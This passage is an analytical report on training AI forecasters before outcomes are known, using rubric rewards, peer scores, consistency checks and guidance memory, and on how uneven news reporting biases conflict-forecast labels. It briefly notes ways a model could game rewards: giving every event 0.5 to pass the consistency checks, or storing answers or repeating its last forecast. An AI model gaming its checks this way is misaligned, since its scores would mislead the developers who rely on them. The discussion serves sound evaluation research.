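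His other main objection is that people don't understand the more complicated methods, so the incentives don't affect them. This matters less for AI, because reinforcement learning finds whatever earns the most reward, even if the model doesn't understand the rule. For the same reason, coordination is a greater danger. A training run resembles Gao's repeated game with many thousands of rounds.

The best comparative evidence is in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, which tested five peer-based scores on 14 sets of human forecasts. Two of the scores were the proxy and surrogate rules, and the other three reward correlation with other forecasters. The researchers ranked the forecasters by each score without using outcomes, then averaged the forecasts of the top 10%, or of the top ten people if that was more. The table gives Brier scores, halved to match the scale in the rest of this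 report.

| Method | Average over 14 datasets | One Good Judgment Project dataset | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all forecasters | 0.145 | 0.087 | 0.237 |
| Top forecasters by surrogate score | 0.113 | 0.040 | 0.261 |
| Top forecasters by proxy score | 0.115 | 0.033 | 0.268 |
| Top forecasters by the three correlation scores | 0.111–0.113 | 0.034–0.035 | 0.268 |

Each of the five scores significantly beat the plain average on at least eight datasets and was significantly worse on only one. On the Good Judgment Project dataset in the table, choosing forecasters by these scores worked about as well as choosing them by the real outcomes would have. The five did about equally well overall, so the choice between them seems to matter less than having many forecasters who know different things.

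In the worst case, 20 people answered 90 questions, and the majority was right on only 62% of them. The selected forecasters did worse than if they had said 50% every time. A weak majority doesn't always cause this. On another dataset, the majority was right only 58% of the time, but four of the five scores still improved on the plain average. Without outcomes, a developer can't tell which situation she is in, but she can find out by waiting for the outcomes of a random sample of her questions and checking the proxy against them.

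## Rewarding research and consistency before the outcome is known

Scoring against outcomes or proxies evaluates only the final probability. A developer can also evaluate how her model arrived at it. If the model gives a peace agreement a 40% chance of lasting after reading one undated blog post, she can give it a lower score immediately, without knowing the outcome or anyone else's forecast. This kind of reward can also show her which step went wrong. But a well-researched, well-argued forecast can still be wrong, so the test is whether models trained this way score better once the outcomes arrive.

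### Grading the research

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. They looked for errors such as overstated evidence and illogical arguments, and confirmed them by hand. The agents picked the right answer about as often in attempts with errors as in attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the result could also mean that these errors hardly affect accuracy, in which case training a model to avoid them would achieve little.

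They trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 that researches each question in stages. At the end of each stage, the model writes a "belief state", which contains its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, a summary of its searches, and a list of what to look up next. The program then deletes the raw search results, so the next stage starts with only the question and the belief state. This keeps long research from overflowing the model's memory and divides the work into pieces that a judge can grade separately.

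The judge is another language model, GLM-5.2, which is not shown the outcome and is instructed not to make its own forecast. It uses a rubric with five headings: search, evidence, inference, probability and record-keeping. Each heading has three criteria worth up to two points each. For example, the forecasting model loses points if it counts several articles based on one report as independent evidence, or if it changes its forecast by more than the new evidence justifies. The reward for each stage is the total divided by 30, but if the model invents a fact, distorts its own notes or forecasts the wrong date, the reward is −1 regardless of the total.

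The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 4,730 example stages, which they chose without regard to whether the forecasts came true. They then trained it on 680 questions with the rubric as the reward, once with GRPO and once with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that uses a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. Training ended by 25 August 2026, and the tests began on 31 August. The table gives Brier scores.

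| Model | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3.6 with rubric rewards (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3.6 with rubric rewards (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Belief states, untrained | – | 0.193 |
| Belief states, fine-tuned on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then rubric rewards (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then rubric rewards (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
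| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market prices | – | 0.134 |

Rubric rewards improved seven of the eight scores that have a baseline. This is good evidence that grading research can make forecasts more accurate, because training used no outcomes and the test questions resolved later. The best model also beat its judge, GLM-5.2, which scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions without belief states, so it probably did more than learn to imitate the judge.

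The size of the improvement is much less certain. With belief states, PPO improved the Polymarket score by 0.015, but without them it made the score 0.017 worse. If two models' scores on a single question typically differ by 0.2, chance alone produces average gaps of about 0.018 over 126 questions. Most of the improvement on Polymarket, from 0.221 to 0.162, came before the rubric rewards, while nearly all of the improvement on ForecastBench came after them.

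The rubric rewards seem to have improved the model's confidence more than its choice of answers. After PPO, the model favored the right side on 97 of the 126 Polymarket questions, one fewer than before. But all 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct.

Some of the gain may also come from market prices. The rubric gives credit for basing a probability on a market price, and the model could search for prices. When asked whether a character in a television series would say "Leprechaun", the GRPO model started at 4% because the word is uncommon. It then found that a central character was half leprechaun, saw a high price for Yes on Polymarket, and raised its forecast to 95%. The answer was Yes. That was sensible research, but looking up prices won't help on questions without a market.

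Chai and colleagues' ablations don't include a version with the prices hidden. They also don't include one trained on outcomes, although the 680 training questions have since resolved. Training a second copy of the model on those outcomes would show whether training with the rubric is better than waiting to train on outcomes, or only better than no training.

The paper includes a proof that an ideal rubric is a better training signal than outcomes. Suppose the model's expected final reward is −0.20 before a stage of research and −0.17 after it. The ideal grade for that stage is the difference, +0.03. On average, training on these grades pushes the model in the same direction as training on outcomes, but without the noise from how each event happens to turn out.

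Nobody knows these differences, and a total of 15 marks for good practice may be a poor estimate of them. On ForecastBench, the GRPO model became more confident but slightly less accurate as it did more research. Between its first and last belief states, its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

### Choosing the rubric by its results

A developer can use past outcomes to choose the criteria for grading a model's reasoning. UniPat AI (2026) describes this approach in a press release for its forecasting system, Echo. The system's model, EchoZ-1.0, trains on questions that are still open, and a rubric grades its reasoning. To find the rubric, a program grades several models' reasoning by many candidate criteria and compares the results with the models' Elo ratings, which rank them by how often they beat each other on resolved questions.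 UniPat AI favors the rubrics that most closely reproduce the Elo ranking.

The search produced 20 criteria for politics. One is whether the model treats the fact that nothing has happened as evidence, and another is whether it distinguishes social media statements from executive actions. Both sound useful for forecasting. *Echo*, an article from the AI news outlet Machine Heart, adds that a language model proposes the criteria and that the search runs separately for each subject.

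This grounds the rubric in real outcomes, but a search like this can easily find patterns that are due to chance. UniPat AI's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search compares rankings of that many models, about one worthless rubric in 20 will have a rank correlation of 0.5 or more with the Elo ranking, so a program that tries hundreds of rubrics will find many of them. Testing the chosen rubric on models that the search didn't use would help rule out a chance match.

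Even if a trait correlates with accuracy across models, rewarding it may not help to train any one model. Stronger models may write tidier reports and also forecast better, but rewarding a weak model for tidiness won't make its forecasts more accurate.

The published results don't show whether the rubrics work. EchoZ leads UniPat AI's own leaderboard with a rating of 1034.2, against 1032.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. The press release doesn't compare EchoZ with a version trained without the rubrics.

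Machine Heart reports that EchoZ had a better Brier score than Polymarket traders on 63.2% of politics questions. A win rate isn't a proper score, because exaggerated forecasts can beat the market on most questions and still score worse on average. The average Brier scores would show whether EchoZ is more accurate than the market or just more extreme.

### Returning to an open question

Temporal-difference learning uses a model's later forecast as the label for an earlier one. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) also have a model forecast the same open question several times, but they use the differences between attempts to improve the model's research. If Tuesday's search turns up an official statistic that was already available on Monday, the model can learn where to look on Wednesday, before the answer is known.

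Their system, Milkyway, changes written guidance and leaves the model's weights alone. For each question it works as follows:

1. On each visit, the model reads the current guidance, researches the question and makes a forecast.
2. The system writes a note with fixed headings: the forecast, the reasons for and against it, where the model looked for evidence, and what remains unclear.
3. From the second visit on, an editing step compares the notes. It identifies where the forecasts or reasons changed and what the model should have tracked, checked or left uncertain.
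4. The editor can then add, revise or retire a few pieces of guidance. It can add at most two per visit, and it may not store facts or predicted answers.
5. Once the question resolves, the system can check the guidance against the outcome and keep, change or drop it.

Without the limits in step 4, the editor could store answers and might instruct the model to repeat its last forecast. The experiments don't test step 5 separately, or whether guidance from one question helps with others.

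With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Milkyway scored 60.85 on one week of FutureX, a weekly forecasting benchmark, and 69.05 on 216 questions from FutureWorld's daily benchmark. The best competing system, MiroFlow, scored 57.55 and 66.27, and GPT-5.4 with an ordinary search tool scored 44.07 and 52.37. Milkyway visited each question three times and submitted its last forecast, whereas MiroFlow and the search baseline had one attempt. Both benchmarks score answers, such as a choice or a number, so the results don't show whether Milkyway gives better probabilities.

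Wei and colleagues ran matched versions on FutureWorld questions to separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of repetition. Each version visited a question once a day for the last four days before resolution. One version used the guidance, and another started from scratch each day. Both had the same tools and the same limit on using them.

| Model and resolution date | Questions | Plain repetition, first to last visit | With guidance, first to last visit | Lead on last visit |
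|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 49.6 to 50.4 | 44.0 to 58.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 53.0 to 60.8 | 50.0 to 66.9 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 56.5 to 60.2 | 55.5 to 68.5 | 8.3 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 60.5 to 65.0 | 55.0 to 70.5 | 5.5 |

The researchers emphasize that the improvement from first to last visit was 9 to 13 points larger with guidance. But the guided version started lower in all four comparisons, even though its guidance was still empty and the two versions were effectively identical. Its lead on the last visit, 5.5 to 8.3 points, is the fairer measure. A version of GPT-5.4 with free-form notes of the same size finished 5.6 and 3.1 points behind the guided one, so some of the benefit may come from having any memory at all.

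Even these leads could be luck. When the researchers ran plain repetition four times on one day, with no new evidence between runs, GPT-5.4 scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9 on 28 questions. Chance differences that large could easily hide or create a six-point lead. The guided version finished ahead in all four comparisons, but three of them use questions from the same day.

The paper's main example has a similar problem. The question was about a statistic on migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the answer was 4.48. The guided version forecast 35.20 on its first visit, after reading the wrong statistic, and then 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24. With plain repetition, the model was still using the wrong statistic at the end and forecast 27.18. The editor needs two notes before it can write guidance, however, so the guided version had none when its forecast fell from 35.20 to 5.46. The guidance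 may have kept the model on the right statistic afterward, but it can't be the reason the model found it.

### Checking that forecasts fit together

A developer can also check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives event A a probability of 0.6 and "not A" a probability of 0.5, though the two should add up to 1. If the model treats these probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A happens and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not A happens, for a sure profit of 10 cents.

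*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) turns this idea into a general measure. A hypothetical trader replaces the model's probabilities with consistent ones and earns the difference in total score. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit she can guarantee whatever the outcomes, and it is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

Take the log score, and let a be the model's probability for A and b its probability for not A. If the trader says p for A and 1 − p for not A, her profit is

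- log[p²/(a(1 − b))] if A happens
- log[(1 − p)²/((1 − a)b)] if it doesn't.

Her guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal, which gives

−2 log[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, she chooses p ≈ 0.55, and her guaranteed profit is about 0.010. The same approach works for other rules of probability, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

The study found that language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores on questions that later resolved. That makes consistency useful for comparing models before outcomes arrive. But the study came out in December 2024, so its models are now about two years old or older. The relationship may be weaker among current models if they rarely make simple logical mistakes. The correlation between models also doesn't show that training a model to be consistent would make it more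 accurate, because a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting.

Averaging two inconsistent forecasts is certain to improve their combined score. The model's two answers imply probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for A, and a developer can replace both with 0.55 without any training. If A happens, the total Brier score for the two questions falls from 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 to 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. If it doesn't, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.605. In general, if the implied probabilities differ by d, averaging them lowers the mean Brier score by d²/4, whatever happens. That is only 0.0025 here, but it would be 0.0225 for a gap of 0.3.

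A reward for consistency lacks this guarantee, because it doesn't specify which forecast to change. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.5, so the model's 0.5 for "not A" was right and its 0.6 for A was too high. Training could make the pair consistent by lowering the forecast for "not A" to 0.4, which would raise the expected loss from error over the two questions from 0.01 to 0.02.

The model could also learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting. If it assigns every event a probability of 0.5, its forecasts for A and not A always add up to 1, and they also satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). Other checks would catch this, since three candidates for one office can't each have a 50% chance of winning. A developer who trains on consistency therefore needs a wide range of checks, including some kept out of training.

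Consistency checks can't catch a forecaster whose errors all agree with each other. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that has to forecast American politics in 2025 from what it knew in 2023, and that considers the 2024 presidential election a coin flip. It could pick a winner and base every other forecast on that guess. Its forecasts would do extremely well half the time and fail completely the other half, but they would be equally consistent in both cases.

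## What a forecaster scored on reports learns to predict

Developers eventually have to check their models against outcomes, however they train them, and they learn of most outcomes through reports. If some events go unreported, the scores reward a model for forecasting reports instead of events. This follows from how proper scores work, so it can happen even when nothing goes wrong in training.

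### From the event to the label

The argument has five premises:

1. Given everything the forecaster knows, the event has probability p.
2. If the event happens, someone reports it with probability s, the reporting rate. If it doesn't happen, someone reports it anyway with probability f, the false-report rate.
3. The resolver answers Yes if there is a report and No if there isn't.
4. Under a strictly proper score, the best forecast is the probability that the label will be 1.
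5. Training moves the model toward the forecasts that score best.

A label of 1 can come from a real event that someone reported or from a false report. Adding the two chances gives the best forecast:

sp + f(1 − p).

*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same relationship for classifiers that learn from faulty labels.

Districts C and D are equally dangerous, but C has a hospital, a press office and several newspapers, while D has one regional newspaper.

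| | District C | District D |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of the event (p) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reporting rate (s) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| False-report rate (f) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Best forecast | 0.284 | 0.104 |
| Cost of an honest 0.30, Brier score | 0.0003 | 0.038 |
| Cost of an honest 0.30, log score | 0.001 | 0.111 |

District D looks almost three times safer than district C. Even if District D's true risk rose to 94%, its best-scoring forecast would be no higher than district C's.

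When scored against reports, a model that honestly forecasts 0.30 for district D loses 0.038 per question, which is more than the improvement from training in the 2025 Polymarket study. Suppose that during GRPO it answers the question twice, with 0.30 and 0.10. On average, 0.30 would score better by 0.04 against events, but it scores worse by almost as much against reports, so training discourages the correct answer. A calibration test against reports wouldn't expose the problem, because if the model says 10.4% for many districts like D, about 10.4% of those questions will resolve Yes.

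False reports matter most when events are rare. If an event has a 1% chance, the forecast that scores best even on district C's reports is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 2.9%, nearly three times the true chance. About two-thirds of the reports that such an event happened are false.

The third and fifth premises are the easiest to question. A careful resolver might notice that nobody covers district D and annul the question, which would replace a wrong label with a missing one. And a model that couldn't tell the districts apart would forecast about 0.19 for both instead of learning separate reporting rates. But a language model reads the name of the place, and a few dozen labels from districts like D are enough to distinguish 10% from 30%. The formula describes only the forecasts that training rewards, so a model that forecasts 0.104 might still represent the 0.30 internally.

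### When the gap doesn't matter

If the question is about the report, a forecaster scored on reports learns to predict what the question is about. "Will ACLED record 25 or more deaths in district D in June?" has a true probability of 0.104, and someone betting on that question wants this number. Naming the source also makes clear what the forecast means. But naming the source doesn't help someone deciding where to send ambulances if she reads 28% for one district and 10% for the other as the risk of a massacre.

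A source's definitions can create a gap between events and its records of them, even when everyone knows what happened. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecast when political leaders would lose power outside their country's rules. Reporters rarely miss the fall of a president, so s should be close to 1. But when Togo's president died in February 2005, the army installed his son before the legal successor could return to the country. A list of coups includes this event, but Archigos, the database of leaders that supplied the outcomes for the forecasts, does not count it as an irregular change.

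Waiting for reports to converge on the truth often works when the problem is delay, as with many of the events that ACLED adds late. It can also work after a war, if someone does the research. The Kosovo Memory Book, compiled by the Humanitarian Law Centre in Belgrade, is thought to list nearly everyone who died in the conflict of 1998–2000. But a 2013 comparison still found estimates of the Khmer Rouge's victims in 1970s Cambodia that ranged from 75,000 to 2.2 million. Waiting helps only to the extent that it raises s. If late reports raise s in district D from 0.3 to 0.5, the best forecast rises from 0.104 to 0.164, which is still little more than half the true chance. ACLED's old releases can't show how many events are still missing, because they measure the delay only for events that eventually appeared.

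Reporting errors change the best forecast even when they are completely random. If 10% of labels are wrong in both directions, the best forecast is 14% for an event with a 5% chance and 34% for one with a 30% chance. *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error* (Imai and Yamamoto, 2010) distinguishes such random errors from errors that are correlated with the outcome. District D has the second kind, since its reporters miss 70% of events but report an event in only 2% of the cases where none happened. If s and f are the same everywhere, and s is larger than f, the riskier place still gets the higher forecast, so a reader who only wants a ranking can treat reporting errors as noise. Under the same conditions, one formula can restore the correct probabilities.

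### How uneven reporting is

Afghanistan is an unusual case in which reports can be checked, because WikiLeaks published the coalition forces' internal log of incidents. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, compared the log with ACLED's record of deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition troops in 2008 and 2009. He divided the country and the two years into units of three sizes, and checked whether each source recorded at least one clash in each unit. The table adds the reporting and false-report rates that his figures imply if the log is complete and correct.

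| Unit | Correlation between the sources | Reporting rate | False-report rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Province, one month | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| District, one week | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Cell about 20 km wide, three days | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.003 |

For a district in a given week, the rates are close to those of district D. ACLED does much better for a whole province over a month, since it has to record only one of possibly many clashes to get the unit right. A question writer can therefore raise s considerably by asking about larger areas and longer periods, but the forecasts are then less useful.

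However, most of the district-weeks that ACLED marks as violent don't appear in the log. Some of those are probably ACLED's errors, and others may be clashes that soldiers failed to log. Weidmann does not assume that either source is more accurate.

In a later paper, *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) matched events in international news reports to the military's records. By his account for the political science site Good Authority, the news reports placed only about half of the 1,077 matched events within 15 km of their true location. Location errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. They were smaller for roadside bombs than for firefights, perhaps because more people see the aftermath of a bomb. The two sources gave the same number of casualties in about half the cases, and the media didn't systematically overcount or undercount.

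That last result is reassuring about the numbers in news reports, but it doesn't cover events that never made the news. Errors in those numbers can also still bias the answers to questions with a threshold. Small clashes are far more common than large ones, so errors of equal size in both directions will push more clashes over a threshold of 25 deaths than under it.

Whether an attack reaches the news depends partly on phone coverage. In 2013, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile coverage, and argued that phones help armed groups organize. But phones also help witnesses reach journalists. If the reporting rate is 0.4 in areas with coverage and 0.3 in areas without it, the areas with coverage will seem a third more violent even if the danger is equal.

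In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) tested this explanation with a military dataset that includes almost every insurgent attack in Afghanistan. He found that mobile coverage reliably predicted whether an attack appeared in the international news. Mobile coverage seemed to increase violence when he counted only the attacks in the news, but the effect disappeared when he counted all of them. He then devised a check for places without military records. Reporters will cover an attack that kills 20 people whether or not there is a phone signal, so an effect that comes from reporting should shrink as attacks get deadlier. He found that the effect did shrink this way in the African data.

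Hollenbach and Pierskalla (2017) disagreed with Weidmann in *A Re-Assessment of Reporting Bias in Event-Based Violence Data*. According to Razakason and colleagues, they found that the effect was stable as they restricted the data to deadlier events, which contradicts Weidmann's result. They also added invented events to areas without coverage, and the effect survived even when they assumed that 25% of events there were missing. That test is useful, but nobody knows whether 25% is enough. They concluded only that there was no strong evidence that reporting explains the whole effect. Weidmann claims that it explains much of the effect, so both could be right.

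Shapiro and Weidmann's *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* found that better cellphone coverage reduced insurgent violence in Iraq. Better reporting can't explain that result, since it would have made violence seem to rise. But a forecaster scored on news reports doesn't need to know how phones affect violence. In the Afghan data, cellphone coverage predicts reporting, so scoring on reports would reward higher forecasts for connected areas even if phones had no effect on violence.

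Von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) found a similar pattern in election violence. In *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data*, they compared media-based databases with surveys of local election monitors and found that the databases missed events throughout the election cycle, particularly in sparsely populated areas. Intimidation, as well as distance, can keep events out of the news. According to ACLED's notes on Afghanistan, journalists there often avoided sensitive subjects, such as violence against civilians, because militants and state forces had threatened and attacked them.

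The missing share also varies. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) reviews several attempts to measure it. International news covered 28.5% of the deadly attacks that insurgents started in Afghanistan in 2008. In Colombia, up to 30% of killings of trade unionists between 1999 and 2008 went unreported. In Syria, the completeness of the records varied so much between places and periods that a change in them could reflect a change in reporting more than a change in the war.

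Vesco and colleagues then studied how inaccurate death tolls are once they enter a database. They surveyed 13 people who compile the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), one of the most widely used records of armed conflict. For a range of recorded death tolls, the compilers said how likely the true number was to fall in various intervals. For an event recorded with 13 deaths, one compiler gave a 64% chance that 13 was exactly right, 19% that the number was between 14 and 24, and 2.5% that it was 25 or more. Combining the answers, the researchers estimate that the compilers expect about two actual deaths when one is recorded (underreporting of about 100%) and about 130 when 100 are recorded (about 30%). Above roughly 23,000 deaths, the compilers expect slight overreporting.

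These are opinions, although from people who know the sources well, and they cover only documented events. They still show how ordinary rules for compiling data can produce wrong labels. If an article reports that "many" people died, UCDP records three deaths. It could therefore record a massacre that killed 31 people in district D as three deaths, and a question about 25 deaths would resolve No even though the newspaper had covered the massacre.

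Databases contain false reports too. Razakason and colleagues describe how Fritz and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how likely each recorded event in the Syrian civil war was to be real. Treating every record as genuine could bias the results. Parties to a war also have reasons to invent some losses and hide others. Vesco and colleagues cite a study of almost 5,000 reports from the war in Ukraine, which found that Russia understated its own deaths by 30% and that both sides overstated the enemy's losses.

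### Twenty-two conflict zones

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect uneven coverage with AI forecasts. Nemkova counted English-language articles in GDELT, a database that indexes the world's news, and divided them by the number of conflict events in ACLED for 22 countries between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, 224 times as many. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, more than any other country, but also the most events, so its ratio was only 4.2.

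Nemkova then asked two models from 2024, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths in a country would exceed 130% of their recent level over a given 30-day period. Of the 660 test cases, 132 were escalations. Llama answered Yes in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least coverage. GPT-4o answered No in all 120 cases from the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting.

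But she gave the models only the name of the country and the dates, so they had little else to judge by. She also trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, on eleven facts about recent violence, without the country's name. Its F1 score was 0.402, compared with 0.374 for Llama and 0.333 for GPT-4o. F1 combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations that the model caught, and answering Yes every time also scores 0.333. When Nemkova added ACLED's event counts for three earlier months to the prompts, the language models' scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. They failed to use that evidence, but the statistical model had better evidence, including recent death tolls. Neither language model is current. Both also had to answer Yes or No, so the results don't show what probabilities they would have given.

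The study can't show whether a model predicts events or reports, because the correct answers come from ACLED, which is built largely from reports. If ACLED shows a calm month in South Sudan, the country may have been calm or the reporters may have been absent. The label is 0 in both cases, and a forecast of escalation is scored as wrong in both. Nemkova acknowledges that ACLED misses more events where the media have less access, so that the true gap in coverage is probably larger than 224 times. If ACLED recorded all of Israel's events but only half of Myanmar's, the gap would double.

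She argues that sparse data can't explain the language models' failure, because the statistical model did about as well in neglected countries as overall. This result shows that past ACLED records predict later ones in those countries. But a model that had learned only the timing of reporters' visits to South Sudan could pass the same test.

Her choice of question removes part of the problem. If ACLED records 30% of deaths in both the earlier and the later period, the ratio of recorded deaths is still right on average. The ratio becomes misleading when the reporting rate changes. Suppose deaths rise by 50% while the reporting rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3, perhaps because the fighting has driven reporters out. Recorded deaths then rise by only 12.5%, so an escalation gets a label of 0.

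The study also doesn't test the two-district argument, since nobody had trained these models on scores from ACLED. If anything, Llama erred in the opposite direction, predicting escalation in all the neglected countries. A proper test would be to train one copy of a model on ACLED's labels and another on labels from a more complete record of the same war, then compare their forecasts for areas with little coverage.

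### Estimating the two rates

A developer can't work out the reporting rate from reports alone. Suppose there are no false reports and 9% of the questions about a district resolve Yes. The district could have a 10% risk and a reporting rate of 0.9, or a 30% risk and a reporting rate of 0.3. The reports would look the same in both cases, however many the developer collected.

If she knows both rates, she can recover the true probability from the reported one, r:

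p = (r − f)/(s − f).

For district D this gives (0.104 − 0.02)/(0.3 − 0.02) = 0.30. The same correction applies to a biased proxy with known error rates.

An audit is the most direct way to find the rates. The developer picks district-months at random, pays investigators to find out what happened from hospital records, graves and interviews, and then checks which events made the news. *Measuring the measurement error*, by Blattman, Jamison and colleagues, describes a similar check on surveys about crime and drug use. Soon after the survey, trained local researchers spent several days talking with and observing a random subsample of the respondents to find out whether their answers were true.

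The sample has to include months without reports. In 1,000 months like district D's, reporters would cover 90 of 300 events, and there would also be 14 false reports. An auditor who checked only the 104 reports would find that 87% were true and might conclude that the labels were good, without ever seeing the 210 events that went unreported.

Audits are also expensive for the precision they provide. Suppose investigators examine 200 random months and find 60 events, 18 of which had been reported. The estimate of s is 0.30, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.12. Even if f is known exactly, the corrected probability for district D could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.51. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, an audit of 200 months would find only about two examples.

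A developer can save money by first looking for places whose records seem odd. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares areas of a city that have similar patterns of recorded crime and flags those that differ from their peers. The paper warns that such a difference doesn't measure missing crime. The flags can still help her decide where to send the investigators, as long as she gives the flagged areas less weight in the final estimate to make up for the extra visits.

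When she can't audit, two independent lists of the same events may be enough. Suppose a newspaper archive lists 60 massacres, a human rights group lists 50, and 30 are on both. The newspapers found 30 of the group's 50, or 60%. If they found the same share of all massacres, their 60 must be 60% of the total, which is therefore

60 × 50/30 = 100.

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different massacres, so 20 are on neither. The newspapers' reporting rate is 0.6, the human rights group's is 0.5, and the combined rate, for massacres on at least one list, is 0.8. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

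The method assumes that every entry is real, so it can't estimate f. If 10 of the newspapers' 60 massacres never happened, the right total is 50 × 50/30 ≈ 83. The method also assumes that the developer can match the entries. If she fails to recognize five of the shared massacres because the two lists put them in different villages, the estimate rises to 60 × 50/25 = 120. This is a serious risk, since half of Afghanistan's news reports misplace events by more than 15 km.

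Weidmann's comparison shows roughly how much this matters. ACLED records violence in 479 province-months, the military log in 503, and both in 429. The estimated total is 562, only nine more than the two sources list between them. For district-weeks, his figures imply a total of about 6,300, of which about 2,800 are in neither source. Some of those 2,800 probably did have violence. But if one source puts a clash in the wrong district or week, the two reports count as separate findings, which inflates the estimate.

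### When the correction fails

Two lists are seldom independent. A human rights group may find out about massacres from the newspapers, and both may be more likely to hear about large ones. In the next table, the lists still contain 60 and 50 massacres, out of an assumed true total of 100.

| On both lists | On at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
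| 20 | 90 | 150 | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 30 |

When the lists copy from each other or share sources, their overlap grows and the estimate of what is missing falls to almost nothing, although more is missing than before. Two databases built from the same news agencies would have this problem. Lists can also overlap too little. Razakason and colleagues summarize research on Guatemala in which newspapers concentrated on towns, while interviews with witnesses gave a mainly rural picture. Comparing those two sources would make the estimated total too high.

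The developer can't detect either problem from two lists, because any overlap between them is consistent with independence for some total number of events. With a third list, she can look only at the events on it and check whether the other two overlap more than they would if they were independent. Even then, an event that is hard for everyone to discover will be missing from all three.

Differences between places can make two lists dependent even if neither copies the other. Suppose 50 massacres happen near towns and 50 in remote areas, and each list independently finds 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Each list then has 50 massacres, with 32 + 2 = 34 in common, so the estimated total is 74. That implies about 8 massacres are missing from both lists, when 34 are. Separate calculations for towns and remote areas would give the right answer, 50 for each. But the remote estimate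 depends on only two shared massacres, and it would have been 100 if the lists had happened to share only one.

Varying rates also undermine the correction itself. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the general problem, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the case. Imagine that a developer audits districts C and D together and finds their average reporting rate, 0.6. She applies it to both:

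- District C: (0.284 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02) ≈ 0.46
- District D: (0.104 − 0.02)/(0.6 − 0.02) ≈ 0.14

The average of the two corrected forecasts is exactly right at 0.30, but district C's forecast, which was almost right before, is now much too high, and district D's is still less than half the true chance. Scored against events, these errors add an average of 0.019 to the Brier score without the correction and 0.024 with it. A pooled audit can thus make the forecasts worse, and a test of the overall average wouldn't reveal it. She needs separate rates for places with good and bad coverage, and probably for large and small events as well, which multiplies the cost of the audit.

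Where she can't do that, she can at least publish a range. Gallop and Weschle recommend in *Assessing the impact of non-random measurement error on inference* that researchers with suspect data routinely test how far their conclusions depend on the size of the error. If she knows only that district D's reporting rate is between 0.2 and 0.5, a reported probability of 0.104 implies a true one between 0.18 and 0.47. That range is wide, but even its lower end is well above the forecast that earns the best score.

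## Questions written and settled from news articles

Developers who need thousands of training questions often have a language model write them from news articles. News coverage then affects both the questions and the answers. If a massacre in some district goes unreported, a developer who asks the same question about every district each month will get a wrong label for that one. A developer who takes her questions from articles will have no question about the massacre, and her model will train on few questions about places with little news coverage.

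### From an article to a training question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, describe how they built OpenForesight, a public set of about 52,000 training questions:

1. They collected 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Three-quarters came from *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times*. Reuters and the Associated Press don't allow automated collection.
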